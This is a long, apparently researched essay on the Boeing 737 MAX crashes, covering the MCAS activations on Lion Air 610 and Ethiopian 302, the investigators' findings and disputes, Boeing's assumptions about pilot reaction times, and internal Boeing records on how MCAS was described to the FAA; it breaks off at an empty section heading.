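The certification test rules that KNKT reproduces allow a brief two-handed pull of at most 75 pounds. By the third movement, the first officer was pulling harder than that. He said twice that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was arranging an altitude with a controller, replied that it was OK. MCAS activated once more at 6:31:53, and the recordings ended within two seconds.

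The first officer's short trim inputs kept resetting MCAS without reversing much of the nose-down trim it had applied. The captain had avoided this by trimming for longer, whether or not he understood why that mattered. In the investigators' simulator sessions, pilots could not hold altitude by pulling back on the column once the uncorrected trim had built up.

### Nine contributing factors

KNKT listed nine factors that contributed to the crash of flight 610:

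1. Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond to malfunctions were consistent with industry guidance but turned out to be wrong.
2. Those assumptions, and an incomplete review of the alerts a single fault could cause, led to the conclusion that MCAS could acceptably rely on one sensor.
3. MCAS's reliance on one sensor made it vulnerable to a false reading.
4. The lack of guidance about MCAS in manuals and training made it harder for crews to respond.
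5. The message about disagreeing vanes did not work, so the crew could not report it and engineers could not use it to find the faulty sensor.
6. The replacement sensor had a calibration error from an earlier repair, and the repairer did not detect it.
7. The installation test did not reveal the error, and investigators could not determine whether the engineer had done the test properly.
8. The log did not mention the stick shaker or the runaway-stabilizer procedure, which deprived both the engineers in Jakarta and the next crew of useful information.
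9. The crew could not manage the alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and the radio calls effectively, because the situation was difficult and because of weaknesses in their flying, use of checklists and communication.

Of the nine contributing factors KNKT listed, the first five concern the aircraft and its documents, and the rest concern the repairer, the airline and the crew. KNKT did not rank them. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, quotes the investigator Nurcahyo Utomo as saying that "the nine factors have to happen together" and reports his view that the crash would not have happened without any one of them. That is a stronger claim than the investigators' definition supports, since a contributing factor may only have made an accident more likely or its consequences worse. A crew with a complete maintenance log might still have crashed, but the biased sensor could not have triggered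 MCAS so easily if the system had compared the two angle-of-attack vanes.

The ninth factor is a criticism of the airline as well as the pilots, because instructors had already noted the same weaknesses in training. The first officer had failed to identify a checklist in 2014 and had difficulty controlling the aircraft by hand in 2016. According to the captain's record for 2017, his work with other crew members needed to improve. Lion Air's maintenance records were also poor. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, which describes an advance copy of the findings, reports that 31 pages were missing from the October logs and that the airline should have grounded the aircraft after its earlier faults.

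### What Boeing and the FAA told pilots in November 2018

On 6 November, eight days after the crash, Boeing issued a bulletin for the flight crew operations manual. It warned that false angle-of-attack data could make the trim system push the nose down for up to 10 seconds at a time. Pilots could interrupt this with the thumb switch, but it could start again about five seconds after they let go. The bulletin directed them to the existing runaway-stabilizer procedure and its cutout switches. It noted that they could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before using those switches. The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November making the procedure mandatory.

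Neither document named MCAS, so pilots who read them learned the symptoms and the remedy, but not that Boeing had added a new function to the aircraft. Boeing named MCAS in a message to operators on 10 November and explained that it worked only in manual flight with the flaps up. That detail could have helped a crew decide what to do before the trim moved.

From then on, airlines knew that MCAS existed. How well each pilot understood it depended on what their airline did with the message, and neither Boeing nor the FAA required simulator practice. Meanwhile, the FAA had estimated the risk of further crashes.

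### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board. The two angle-of-attack vanes agreed during the take-off run, but shortly after lift-off the left one jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3. The left stick shaker started, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings began to differ from the first officer's. The crew reported "a flight control problem" to controllers, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

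The crew engaged the autopilot, which kept MCAS inactive, but the aircraft rolled slightly from side to side and the autopilot later disengaged. MCAS then gave four nose-down commands. According to KNKT's summary of the preliminary Ethiopian findings, only three moved the stabilizer. The crew used electric trim to counter MCAS, carried out the runaway-stabilizer checklist and moved the cutout switches. They then found they could not trim by hand.

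Investigators would expect an MCAS command to produce no stabilizer movement while the cutout switches are off, and KNKT interpreted the same pattern on flight 043 that way. The Ethiopian crew most likely cut the power, could not turn the wheel, and restored the power to use the thumb switch. That would have allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer again, as it had when the captain of flight 043 restored the power.

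| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between vanes | about 21 degrees | about 21 degrees | about 59 degrees |
| Stick shaker | take-off to landing | most of the flight | until near the end |
| MCAS commands | repeated; captain responded after three | at least 26 after the flaps came up for the second time | four, of which three moved the stabilizer |
| Electric trim by the crew | used between activations | at least 34 nose-up inputs | used against MCAS |
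| Cutout switches | used, reversed and used again | not used | used |
| Trim by hand | worked | not tried | did not work |

Unlike the crew of flight 610, the Ethiopian crew flipped the switches, as the November bulletin prescribed. Disclosure may have helped them diagnose the problem, but the evidence for this is weak because the captain of flight 043 found the same solution without a bulletin. There is also no way to tell how much the Ethiopian pilots remembered of what Boeing had sent to airlines.

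Even after Boeing disclosed MCAS, the pilots had no easy way to recover once the stabilizer was far out of trim. At high speed, the force of the air on the tail can make the manual trim wheel too stiff to turn, so they needed to trim electrically before cutting power to the electric trim. Boeing's bulletin mentioned this only as an option. Pilots would normally practise in a simulator to learn to do it at the right moment, with the stick shaker running and the ground close.

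Written notices were not enough for this crew, but they might have helped the crew of flight 610, who had a smaller sensor error and kept control for five minutes after the second flap retraction. If they had known about MCAS, they might have found the cutout switches or extended the flaps in that time.

### The dispute over the Ethiopian report

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* on 23 December 2022, almost four years after the crash. Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments* quotes the bureau's finding that the most probable cause was "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS". The contributing factors it listed included the design of MCAS, the certification of the MAX and Boeing's training material, but not the crew's actions.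 Amdeye Ayalew, who led the investigation, blamed Boeing for failing to disclose the problems with MCAS "early and attentively", according to Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 boeing 737* (2022).

Under international rules, countries that take part in an investigation can comment on the draft report, and the lead investigators must either incorporate the comments or, if asked, attach them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2022) published its comments four days after the report because the Ethiopian bureau had not included them. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, which had assisted the investigation at Ethiopia's request, also responded to the report in a statement on 3 January, *Safety investigation into the accident to the Boeing 737 registered ET-AVJ* (2023). According to Flightradar24, the Ethiopian bureau had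 linked to outdated versions of the American and French comments.

Neither agency disputed that MCAS had helped cause the crash. The NTSB wanted the probable cause to also state that Ethiopian Airlines had failed to make sure its crews could respond as the November bulletin and directive described, and that a foreign object had hit the aircraft and broken the vane. The BEA concentrated on the period between the vane's failure and the first MCAS activation. It believed that the pilots' inadequate actions and poor cooperation with each other had contributed to the accident.

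The Ethiopian bureau attributed the vane's false reading to electrical problems in the aircraft, which would make Boeing responsible for a manufacturing fault as well as the software. The NTSB replied in January 2023 that the evidence did not support this, and that the bureau had substantially changed the draft after the Americans reviewed it. The NTSB (2023) also repeated its complaint that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance.

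All of these agencies came from countries with a stake in the result. The Ethiopian government owns the airline, and the NTSB represented the country that built and certified the aircraft. The BEA's position is harder to explain as a defence of Boeing, since Airbus has its headquarters in France. The Americans and the French have the better case on the narrow question of whether the final report should have examined the crew's actions. An investigation is meant to prevent future accidents, and airlines can learn from a crew's difficulties without blaming them for the crash. John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked on safety at Delta Air Lines and Airbus, made this point in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. He thought the Ethiopian bureau should have explored more fully why the crew "failed to take meaningful action".

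That last phrase is too harsh, because the pilots trimmed against MCAS and used the cutout switches. But the Ethiopian bureau focused so narrowly that it left others to settle the argument about the pilots' skill and judgement.

### How much better flying could have done

The argument that the crews were at fault has some merit. The captain of flight 043 regained control of an aircraft with the same faulty sensor as flight 610. The captain of flight 610 countered MCAS repeatedly, then handed control to his first officer without any recorded warning. The first officer could not promptly find a checklist listed in the index on the handbook's front cover. The Ethiopian crew had the advantage of a published procedure.

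Arguably, good basic flying could also have kept the Ethiopian crew out of trouble before MCAS activated. The checklist for unreliable airspeed starts with disconnecting the autopilot and the automatic throttle, switching off the flight directors and setting a known pitch and thrust. With the flaps up, these are four degrees nose-up and 75 percent on the engine gauge. The Ethiopian pilots engaged the autopilot with the stick shaker running, and the engines stayed close to take-off thrust. The aircraft reached a very high speed, which would have made the trim wheel harder to turn. A crew that had slowed down, left the flaps extended and returned to the airport might never have encountered MCAS.

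Before November 2018, pilots could not know that leaving the flaps extended would keep MCAS from activating. The crew of flight 610 stopped MCAS by extending the flaps, then retracted them again. Criticising that as poor airmanship assumes knowledge that Boeing had withheld. Comparisons with the previous flight, 043, have the same problem, because its captain knew about the new sensor and had a third pilot in the cockpit. The crew of flight 610 had neither advantage, partly because that captain's log entry was incomplete.

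Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise and counter unwanted trim quickly. According to KNKT, its engineers tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer without simulating the failed vane, so the pilots did not have to deal with the stick shaker and conflicting instruments at the same time. If ordinary licensed crews could not respond as Boeing assumed under real conditions, that is evidence against the assumption, even where the crews made mistakes. Three flights are far too few to estimate how often crews would have coped, but two of the three crashed, which suggests there was little margin for error.

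The recordings do not show what the pilots believed. Investigators could interview the crew of flight 043, but the voice recording was only about two hours long and did not include that flight, which had taken place the previous evening. They had a voice recording of flight 610 but no surviving crew to interview. The first officer's brief trim inputs could mean that he did not realise how far the stabilizer had moved, or that he expected a short correction to be enough, as it normally would. The captain's reply that it was OK could have been reassurance, or the captain, who was talking to the controller, may not have taken in what the first officer was telling him.

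The flight recorders and investigations also do not show how much a fuller manual and an hour of practice would have helped. The captain of flight 610 undid 21 nose-down movements after the second flap retraction, so he could handle the immediate problem. In the published excerpts, he never remarks that the trim is moving by itself. He may have thought the Speed Trim System was moving it.

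## What tests of pilots show about the response Boeing assumed

Simulator tests can show how a typical crew would have responded to a false MCAS activation better than three flights can, because testers can put many crews through the same failure. Boeing's pilots flew simulated failures of this kind as early as 2012 to help the company decide how severely to rate an MCAS failure. That rating determined how much protection the design needed.

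### How engineers rate a failure

A manufacturer seeking certification prepares a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways its systems could fail and rates the effect of each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A major failure may remove a backup, add to the crew's workload or make the aircraft harder to control. A catastrophic failure would probably kill several people and would normally destroy the aircraft.

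The rating sets the standard that equipment, procedures and training have to meet, and the worst failures must be the rarest. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes FAA guidance for smaller aircraft under which no single failed part should be able to cause a catastrophe.

Engineers can seldom rate a failure from the machinery alone, because the outcome depends on what the pilots do next. When the stabilizer moves nose-down, the aircraft loses a little height if the pilot reverses the movement within seconds, but may crash if nobody does. The manufacturer therefore has to assume a response when it rates the failure. Assuming a quick and reliable one leads to a mild rating, which permits a simpler design. Boeing rated false MCAS activation mildly enough that the system did not need a second angle-of-attack vane.

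In November 2018 a Boeing official defended this reasoning to the union that represents American Airlines' pilots. He denied that a single fault could make MCAS fail, arguing that the "function and trained pilot are part of the system". A union official replied that the Lion Air pilots hadn't even known the system was on the aircraft. Every airliner relies on its pilots to deal with some failures, but a manufacturer that counts pilots as a safeguard needs to know how reliably they will respond.

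### The ratings Boeing gave MCAS

Boeing's documents contain different findings for different conditions. The first row below comes from the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which examined how Boeing had evaluated MCAS. The other rows come from Boeing's internal list of MCAS requirements.

| Failure | Flight condition | Boeing's finding |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS moves the stabilizer to its limit when it should not | Normal flight | Major |
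| The stabilizer runs away and the pilot reacts in about 4 seconds | Wind-up turn | Hazardous |
| The stabilizer runs away and the pilot takes more than 10 seconds | Wind-up turn | Catastrophic |

After Boeing made MCAS stronger in March 2016, its pilots evaluated the failure again in a motion simulator and concluded that the ratings did not need to change.

Boeing gave the NTSB three reasons for the "major" rating. Pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the column getting heavier. They could return to level flight with either the column or the trim. If the nose-down trim was continuous, they would recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it.

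The last of these reasons did not fit MCAS well, because its trim stopped and restarted. A pilot who had learned to watch for a stabilizer that keeps moving could reasonably think the problem had gone away. The second reason applied only at first, because two uncorrected activations made the column too heavy to move in the Indonesian investigators' simulator.

### Where the four seconds came from

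According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, FAA guidance presumes that pilots will recognise a runaway stabilizer and complete the procedure within four seconds. Boeing assumed the same for MCAS. The guidance the committee cites is an FAA circular on autopilots and related systems. The four assumptions that Boeing described to the NTSB include "immediate action" by the pilot to relieve the force on the column, but no number of seconds. Boeing's list of MCAS requirements does include four seconds, as the typical reaction time its engineers had observed in the simulator.

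The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked for research behind the FAA's guidance on recognition and reaction times and found none. It added that pilots in real accidents may take much longer to recognise and respond to a fault.

A few seconds' delay in reacting made little difference with the first version of MCAS but a good deal with the second. The table shows how many degrees of nose-down trim a pilot would face on first reacting, given the normal rate of 0.27 degrees a second and each version's limit for a single movement.

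| Time before the pilot reacts | First version of MCAS | After the redesign, at low Mach numbers | Runaway with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The first version of MCAS reached its limit in little more than two seconds, so a slow pilot had no more to correct than a quick one. After the redesign, a slow pilot had to correct more than twice as much as a quick one. The first corrections in both crashes were slow by this standard. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain first used electric trim about 12 seconds after MCAS started to move the stabilizer.

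### The test pilot who took more than ten seconds

On 1 November 2012 a Boeing engineer wrote to two test pilots about recent simulator sessions in which the stabilizer had run away during a wind-up turn. One pilot, helped by what the engineer called "teamwork", had recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other, with less teamwork in trimming the nose back up, had taken more than 10 seconds to use the cutout switch and had found the result "catastrophic".

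The engineer then asked whether pilots with "training/knowledge of the [MCAS] system" would respond quickly enough for the failure to be rated hazardous, or whether Boeing should "step up to catastrophic" on the assumption that some pilots would not recognise the failure in time.

Boeing settled on a rating of hazardous for the failure and repeated it in almost the same words in six revisions of its MCAS requirements between July 2015 and June 2018. The failure was hazardous "with pilot training to recognize the runaway and use of teamwork", but catastrophic if the pilot reacted slowly, because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding.

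Boeing had therefore made the milder rating conditional on training. One of the six revisions is dated 30 March 2016, the day Boeing's leaders approved the stronger MCAS and the company asked the FAA to let it remove the system from the pilots' manual. Boeing could argue that every 737 pilot had already trained for a runaway stabilizer, and that the condition as written requires nothing more. But the engineer who raised the question in 2012 thought that knowing about MCAS itself might affect how fast pilots reacted, and removing MCAS from the manual took that knowledge away.

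The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes the 2012 session as a test of uncommanded MCAS activation, which is slightly misleading. In Boeing's requirements, the stabilizer kept moving until the pilot reacted, but the first version of MCAS stopped after 0.6 degrees. The slow pilot therefore probably faced something worse than a single false activation of that version. The redesign removed most of that difference at low Mach numbers. Boeing kept the old wording about reaction times in its requirements, although the test now resembled a failure that a single bad vane could cause.

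Michael Teal, the MAX's chief engineer, told congressional staff that he first heard of the slow reaction while preparing for their interview in 2020. He said he had always known that a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. Stephen Dickson, who then headed the FAA, said the agency had known that an MCAS failure could look like a runaway stabilizer, which pilots train for.

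Neither answer addresses what was new in the result, which was that a professional test pilot had tried to respond and had been too slow. Everyone already knew that the aircraft would be lost if the pilot did nothing. Two pilots are still far too few to estimate how many others would have been slow. Boeing's later phrase, "a slow reaction time scenario", could mean that the test pilot had waited on purpose, though the engineer's remark about teamwork suggests that he had not. A larger trial with airline pilots could have answered both questions. Boeing had more than four years before certification to run one, and it has no record of telling the FAA about the result it already had.

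### The alerts that Boeing left out

Boeing tested a false activation for its hazard assessment by moving the simulator's stabilizer at the speed and for the time that MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and they felt the column get heavier. Boeing did not simulate a cause for the activation. It told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate the pilots' response to MCAS whatever the cause.

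Leaving out the cause made the test much easier because it also removed the stick shaker and the disagreeing airspeed and altitude displays. The written safety assessment of the trim system that the NTSB reviewed did not cover these alerts either. Boeing had measured how pilots responded to moving trim on an aircraft with no other faults, but the crews of all three flights were already dealing with other alerts when the trim began to move.

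During development, Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated false activations. According to Boeing's December 2018 presentation to the FAA, they deemed these "no worse than single unintended MCAS activation". That is true only if pilots fully correct each stabilizer movement before the next one.

The NTSB found that none of the crews on the three flights had responded as Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots. The NTSB reviewed documents and preliminary accident reports and did not run an experiment. It could therefore establish that Boeing had not tested its assumption under realistic conditions, but not how a larger group of pilots would have performed.

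Boeing applied the same assumptions to flight controls on all its aircraft, and they were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. The weakness was known by 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and the industry reported that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make an error with a particular design. Similar confusion had also occurred on an Airbus. In 2009 an Air France A330 crashed into the Atlantic after its airspeed probes became blocked, and French investigators concluded that the succession of failure messages had not helped the crew to diagnose the fault.

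The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, which covered four kinds of work:

- The FAA should make Boeing reassess the MAX with every alert that might accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It should require the same of manufacturers for all other American airliners.
- It should notify foreign regulators and encourage them to check aircraft they had certified.
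- It should develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots' responses, with help from the industry and specialists in human factors, and write those methods into its rules and guidance.
- It should develop standards for cockpit systems that tell pilots which problem to deal with first, and then require such systems on airliners.

The NTSB (2019) sent the recommendations to Dickson on 26 September and asked him to reply within 90 days.

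### Airline pilots in the simulator

In December 2019, nine months after regulators grounded the MAX, crews from American, United, Southwest and Aeromexico flew a series of emergencies in a simulator. Some of the failures resembled those on the two flights that crashed. The simulator ran Boeing's revised flight-control software, and the pilots had taken a revised training course that Boeing proposed. Claims Journal (2020) carried a Bloomberg report on the results, based on a letter the FAA sent to Boeing in February 2020.

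No crew lost the aircraft, but the FAA described extensive errors. Crews did not finish the emergency checklists related to MCAS. They had difficulty with the procedures for failed sensors, false airspeed and altitude readings, and the autopilot. Some pilots misunderstood what the autopilot was doing, and the aircraft's warnings distracted them.

The published account doesn't give the number of crews or how many made each error, so readers can't calculate an error rate from it. But it shows that a revised course did not prepare these pilots to carry out the procedures reliably, even when they had studied them recently. Boeing had changed the software by the time of these tests, which gave the pilots an advantage over the crews of 2018 and 2019. No crew crashed, but this may be due to the software as much as the pilots' skill.

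On 7 January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator sessions for all MAX pilots, which both it and the FAA had resisted for months, according to AIN (2020). Boeing gave the test results and the changes to the aircraft as its reasons. The FAA said in its February letter that further training requirements might follow. It also asked a joint board of training specialists from the United States, Europe, Canada and Brazil to conduct similar reviews.

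### Startle and surprise

Psychologists distinguish two reactions that could slow a pilot down. Startle is the body's response to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm, and can develop into general stress. Surprise is a response to an unexpected event, and lasts until the person works out an explanation. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that startle is "real and it is huge" and interferes with quick analysis.

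Laboratory experiments partly support him. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (2023) describes work by Thackray and Touchstone, who exposed people to a loud noise while they performed a simulated air traffic control task. Research of this kind found effects on simple reactions lasting one to three seconds, and on information processing lasting 30 to 60 seconds. If a pilot tapped the trim switch after MCAS's first full movement, the second would be complete about 24 seconds after the first began, when the pilot's information processing could still be affected.

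A more recent experiment tested pilots on a failure much like the one on the MAX. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) put 26 professional pilots in a moving simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft. Each flew eight short scenarios alone. In one, a bird strike on the angle-of-attack sensor at 800 feet set off a continuous false stall alarm and the stick shaker. Others included an engine failure, a lightning strike and two uneventful flights.

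While flying, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and had to click a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. The researchers compared each pilot's speed at this task in the 28 seconds after an event with their speed at it on the runway. After every scenario, the pilots rated how startled and how surprised they had been. Pilots who reported more startle processed the numbers significantly more slowly, after the researchers adjusted for differences between individuals and scenarios. Surprise was not significantly associated with performance.

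This is good evidence that startle can slow a pilot's thinking, but startle explains only part of what happened on the MAX. On flight 610, MCAS first activated about two minutes after the stick shaker started. If the laboratory figures are a fair guide, the initial startle should have worn off by then. The crew still had to work out why the nose kept dropping while the alarm was running and the instruments disagreed. Chen and colleagues' number task was not designed to measure how well pilots diagnose a problem like this. Their false stall alarm also required no action from the pilot, whereas the false reading on flight 610 caused MCAS to move the stabilizer repeatedly.

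The NTSB's study cites research that is closer to the crew's problem. Barbara Burian, Immanuel Barshi and Key Dismukes, writing for NASA in 2005, found that competing alerts can overload pilots and narrow their attention, so that they respond late or deal with the wrong problem first. An FAA team reported in 1996 that secondary warnings can make it hard to identify the original failure. Both findings predate the MAX and concern automation that pilots know about. A function missing from the manual can only make the diagnosis harder, because pilots have not learned the correct explanation.

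### What volunteers know in advance

Pilots in a simulator test expect something to go wrong. Boeing's test pilots had come to evaluate a runaway stabilizer, so they hardly needed to diagnose the problem, and the airline crews tested in December 2019 had just studied MCAS. Airline pilots may fly for years without a serious failure and have no reason to expect one on any given flight.

The number task accompanied every startling event, so pilots could have learned to treat it as a warning. Chen and colleagues added extra rounds of it at quiet moments and included uneventful flights. But they had told the pilots beforehand what startle and surprise were. They planned more scenarios meant to surprise than to startle because they expected pilots in a simulator to be hard to surprise. After finding no effect of surprise, they called for more realistic ways of producing it.

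Pilots in a simulator test expect emergencies, which mostly makes them look better than they would be in service. A quick response in a simulator is therefore only weak evidence that pilots would respond quickly on a real flight, but a slow response is a serious warning. For this reason, Boeing should have given the 2012 test more attention, even though it was small. Tests can also make pilots perform worse, because several emergencies in one session can tire a crew and being watched by a regulator may make them nervous. These effects might account for some of the errors in December 2019, but probably not all of them.

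### Knowing, having a procedure and having practised

The claim that pilots could have saved the aircraft if they had known about MCAS can mean several things. Pilots might know that the system exists, have a written procedure for its failure, or have practised that procedure with all the alarms running. The table shows what the different crews had and what happened to them.

| Crew | What they had | Outcome |
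|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 043 | Runaway-stabilizer procedure, no knowledge of MCAS | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | The same | Crashed |
| Ethiopian 302 | The procedure and Boeing's notices of November 2018 | Crashed |
| Airline crews, December 2019 | Revised procedures, revised training and revised software | Many errors, no aircraft lost |

No crew in the table had practised against the original MCAS with a failed vane, and the crews differed in other ways too, so comparing them can't measure the effect of knowing about MCAS. The comparison does show that pilots could survive without knowing about it, and that having a written procedure did not guarantee that pilots would follow it, even in a simulator.

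After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff removed the only mention of MCAS from a draft of the emergency directive. Dickson later explained that an unfamiliar name could have confused pilots in an emergency, and that the agency wanted them to recognise a runaway stabilizer "instead of attempting to troubleshoot MCAS". This makes some sense, because one procedure covered every cause of a runaway, and a crew close to the ground should act before it investigates.

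Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who studies how people understand complex systems, disagreed. She told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the directive had left pilots with an "insufficient mental model of MCAS". She thought the directive's long list of symptoms did not point clearly to the failure, and that the signs differed from those of an ordinary runaway. She considered it even more serious that the FAA had not required training in how to identify the problem and carry out the procedure.

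Endsley's argument is the stronger one for flight 610. The FAA's concern applies to a crew with seconds to act, but the flight 610 crew fought MCAS for more than six minutes after the second flap retraction. They needed to recognise that trim which stopped and started again was a reason to use the cutout switches, and they could do that without troubleshooting the software. They would have learned this from a short description of MCAS, which would probably have improved their chances, although nobody can say by how much.

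The Ethiopian crew, who found the switches but could not trim by hand, probably needed practice more than they needed further written instructions. In the trials of December 2019, pilots who had completed a revised course still made mistakes with the procedures, which supports this indirectly. But the trials had no comparison group with simulator practice, so they don't show how much such practice would have helped.

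A direct test would have given ordinary airline crews the original software and a failed angle-of-attack vane, with all the alerts that failure sets off. Some crews would have known about MCAS, others would have known about it and practised responding to it, and the rest would have known nothing about it. Boeing had the simulators and the software to run this test before the MAX entered service.

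## What Boeing's internal documents show about why pilots were not told

In emails, meeting notes, chat messages and letters from 2012 to 2019, Boeing's staff discussed what to call MCAS and whom to tell about it. Many of these records are public because investigators obtained them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quoted some in its report, and the Department of Justice quoted others in its criminal cases against Boeing and Mark Forkner, the company's former chief technical pilot for the 737.

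The committee's staff and the Department of Justice were both building a case and chose what to quote. Many of the emails that the staff cite remain in the committee's files, so outsiders can't read what came before or after a quoted line. In 2024 the department used a list of 55 agreed facts to support a proposed plea agreement with Boeing. Relatives of the people who died in the crashes have complained that the department left out too much. Their *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (2024) calls the list a "limited recitation" and proposes additions.

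Most of the employees who wrote the relevant messages ranked some way below Boeing's top executives. The messages are good evidence of what these employees thought at the time, but weaker evidence of what the company as a whole intended.

### The light that Boeing dropped

On 8 November 2012 Boeing's engineers produced a design memo with a mock-up of a cockpit light that would come on if MCAS failed to activate. The light would have made pilots aware of MCAS, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure points out, and they would have had to learn what the light meant.

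Boeing later dropped the light. Boeing's John Hamilton told the committee in October 2019 that the company had built the light's function into the existing Speed Trim failure light.

According to notes of a meeting in May 2014, the engineers were still debating whether the aircraft should alert the crew to an MCAS failure. They would rate the failure as minor if it did and as major if it did not. The note-taker asked whether they could do without an alert: "after all, what would the crew do?" The notes also include the option of using the Speed Trim light, with a caution that the Speed Trim System was "not all that reliable".

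These are engineering arguments, and none of the quoted lines mentions training or cost. The question about the crew was also reasonable, because if MCAS became unavailable, the pilots would have had little to do except avoid steep turns and stalls, which they would avoid anyway. Dropping the light made pilots less likely to learn about MCAS, but these records are weak evidence that Boeing dropped the light for that purpose.

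### The training goal and the meeting of 2013

Boeing's records from the spring of 2013 show a commercial reason. On 4 May Michael Teal, the MAX's chief engineer, sent senior colleagues a list of 14 unresolved issues. One was how to keep differences training to Level B and to 16 hours or less. The two concerns he named were the rule on crew alerts and a change to the autopilot's roll control that adding MCAS had made necessary.

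The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites this email as evidence of concern that MCAS could increase training. That is close to what Teal wrote, but he was worried about a side effect of MCAS on the autopilot, not about pilots having to learn MCAS itself. Nobody disputes that the programme's leaders set Level B as a goal. Teal later told the committee's staff that it "was a design objective" and that meeting such requirements was part of his job.

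Later that month, a group of employees below that level met to discuss the name. A 21 May entry in Boeing's database for tracking such items describes the problem they wanted to solve: "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". The cost would come from changes to manuals and training. The recommended action was to look into deleting the name MCAS and describing the function as "revised speed trim".

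On 7 June one of the employees circulated a summary of the group's decision. The employee wrote that there might be "greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was a new function. The group therefore planned to keep using the name inside Boeing but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. They would make sure that a presentation to European regulators matched this description.

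They also decided to check the plan with an authorized representative, one of the Boeing employees who do certification work for the FAA. The representative agreed with it. According to the summary, Boeing could now keep the name "while not driving additional work due to training impacts and maintenance manual expansions".

This is the clearest evidence of motive in the published documents. Boeing employees chose how to describe a flight-control function to regulators at least partly because a fuller description might have led the FAA to scrutinize it more and require more training. The authorized representative, who was supposed to look after the FAA's interests, approved the plan to avoid this.

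Boeing's lawyers gave a milder account of the meeting in a September 2020 letter to the committee. They wrote that the team had considered dropping the name MCAS, recommended keeping it, and closed the item once their manager agreed. This was all true, but the committee objected that the letter omitted the other recommendation, to describe MCAS externally as an addition to Speed Trim.

The meeting also has limits as evidence. No senior managers attended, and the group discussed how to describe MCAS to the FAA, not whether to disclose it. The group did not decide to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual; Boeing asked to do that almost three years later. The committee treats the 2013 plan as the origin of that request. This is plausible, since Boeing still wanted to protect Level B, but it is an inference from the sequence of events.

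### Two audiences at the FAA

Before American airlines could fly the MAX, the FAA had to decide whether the aircraft was safe and how much training its pilots needed. Separate groups with different staff and managers made these decisions, and Boeing used separate teams to deal with them. The table follows the statement of facts that Boeing accepted in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021).

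| FAA staff | What they decided | Boeing team that informed them | Whether Boeing told them MCAS now worked at low speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification staff | Whether the aircraft met safety standards | A team responsible for certification | Yes |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | What training pilots needed | Flight Technical Team, which Forkner led | No |

The Aircraft Evaluation Group publishes its decision in a Flight Standardization Board report. American airlines must base their pilot training on this report, so if it leaves out a system, their courses may too.

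In June 2015 Forkner and other Boeing employees briefed the group on MCAS, describing it as a function for high-speed wind-up turns. According to the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2021) of Forkner, they said that MCAS worked only between Mach 0.7 and 0.8. Boeing had not yet redesigned MCAS, so the description was broadly accurate.

### The request of 30 March 2016

Boeing's programme leaders met at 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016 and approved the more powerful version of MCAS. At 11.16 a.m. Forkner emailed an official in the Aircraft Evaluation Group asking for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. He wrote that the system "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", meaning outside the range of conditions in which airlines normally fly. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed.

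The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not determine whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he wrote to the FAA, so the timing does not prove that Boeing strengthened the system and hid it in a single morning. Messages he sent that November suggest that he did not know. If so, he and the FAA official were both discussing a version of MCAS that Boeing had just replaced.

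Forkner's reason was fair for the first version of MCAS and arguably for the second, because a working MCAS would still have acted only at high angles of attack, which airline pilots seldom reach. But with the second version, a broken vane could now trigger MCAS in an ordinary climb. His argument didn't cover such failures, although pilots rely on their manuals most when something has gone wrong.

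An FAA official knew that MCAS existed and agreed that pilots did not need to read about it, which complicates the claim that Boeing hid the system from the agency. The official might have decided differently if told that MCAS could now move the stabilizer about four times as far as before, and at low speed.

### Forkner's messages

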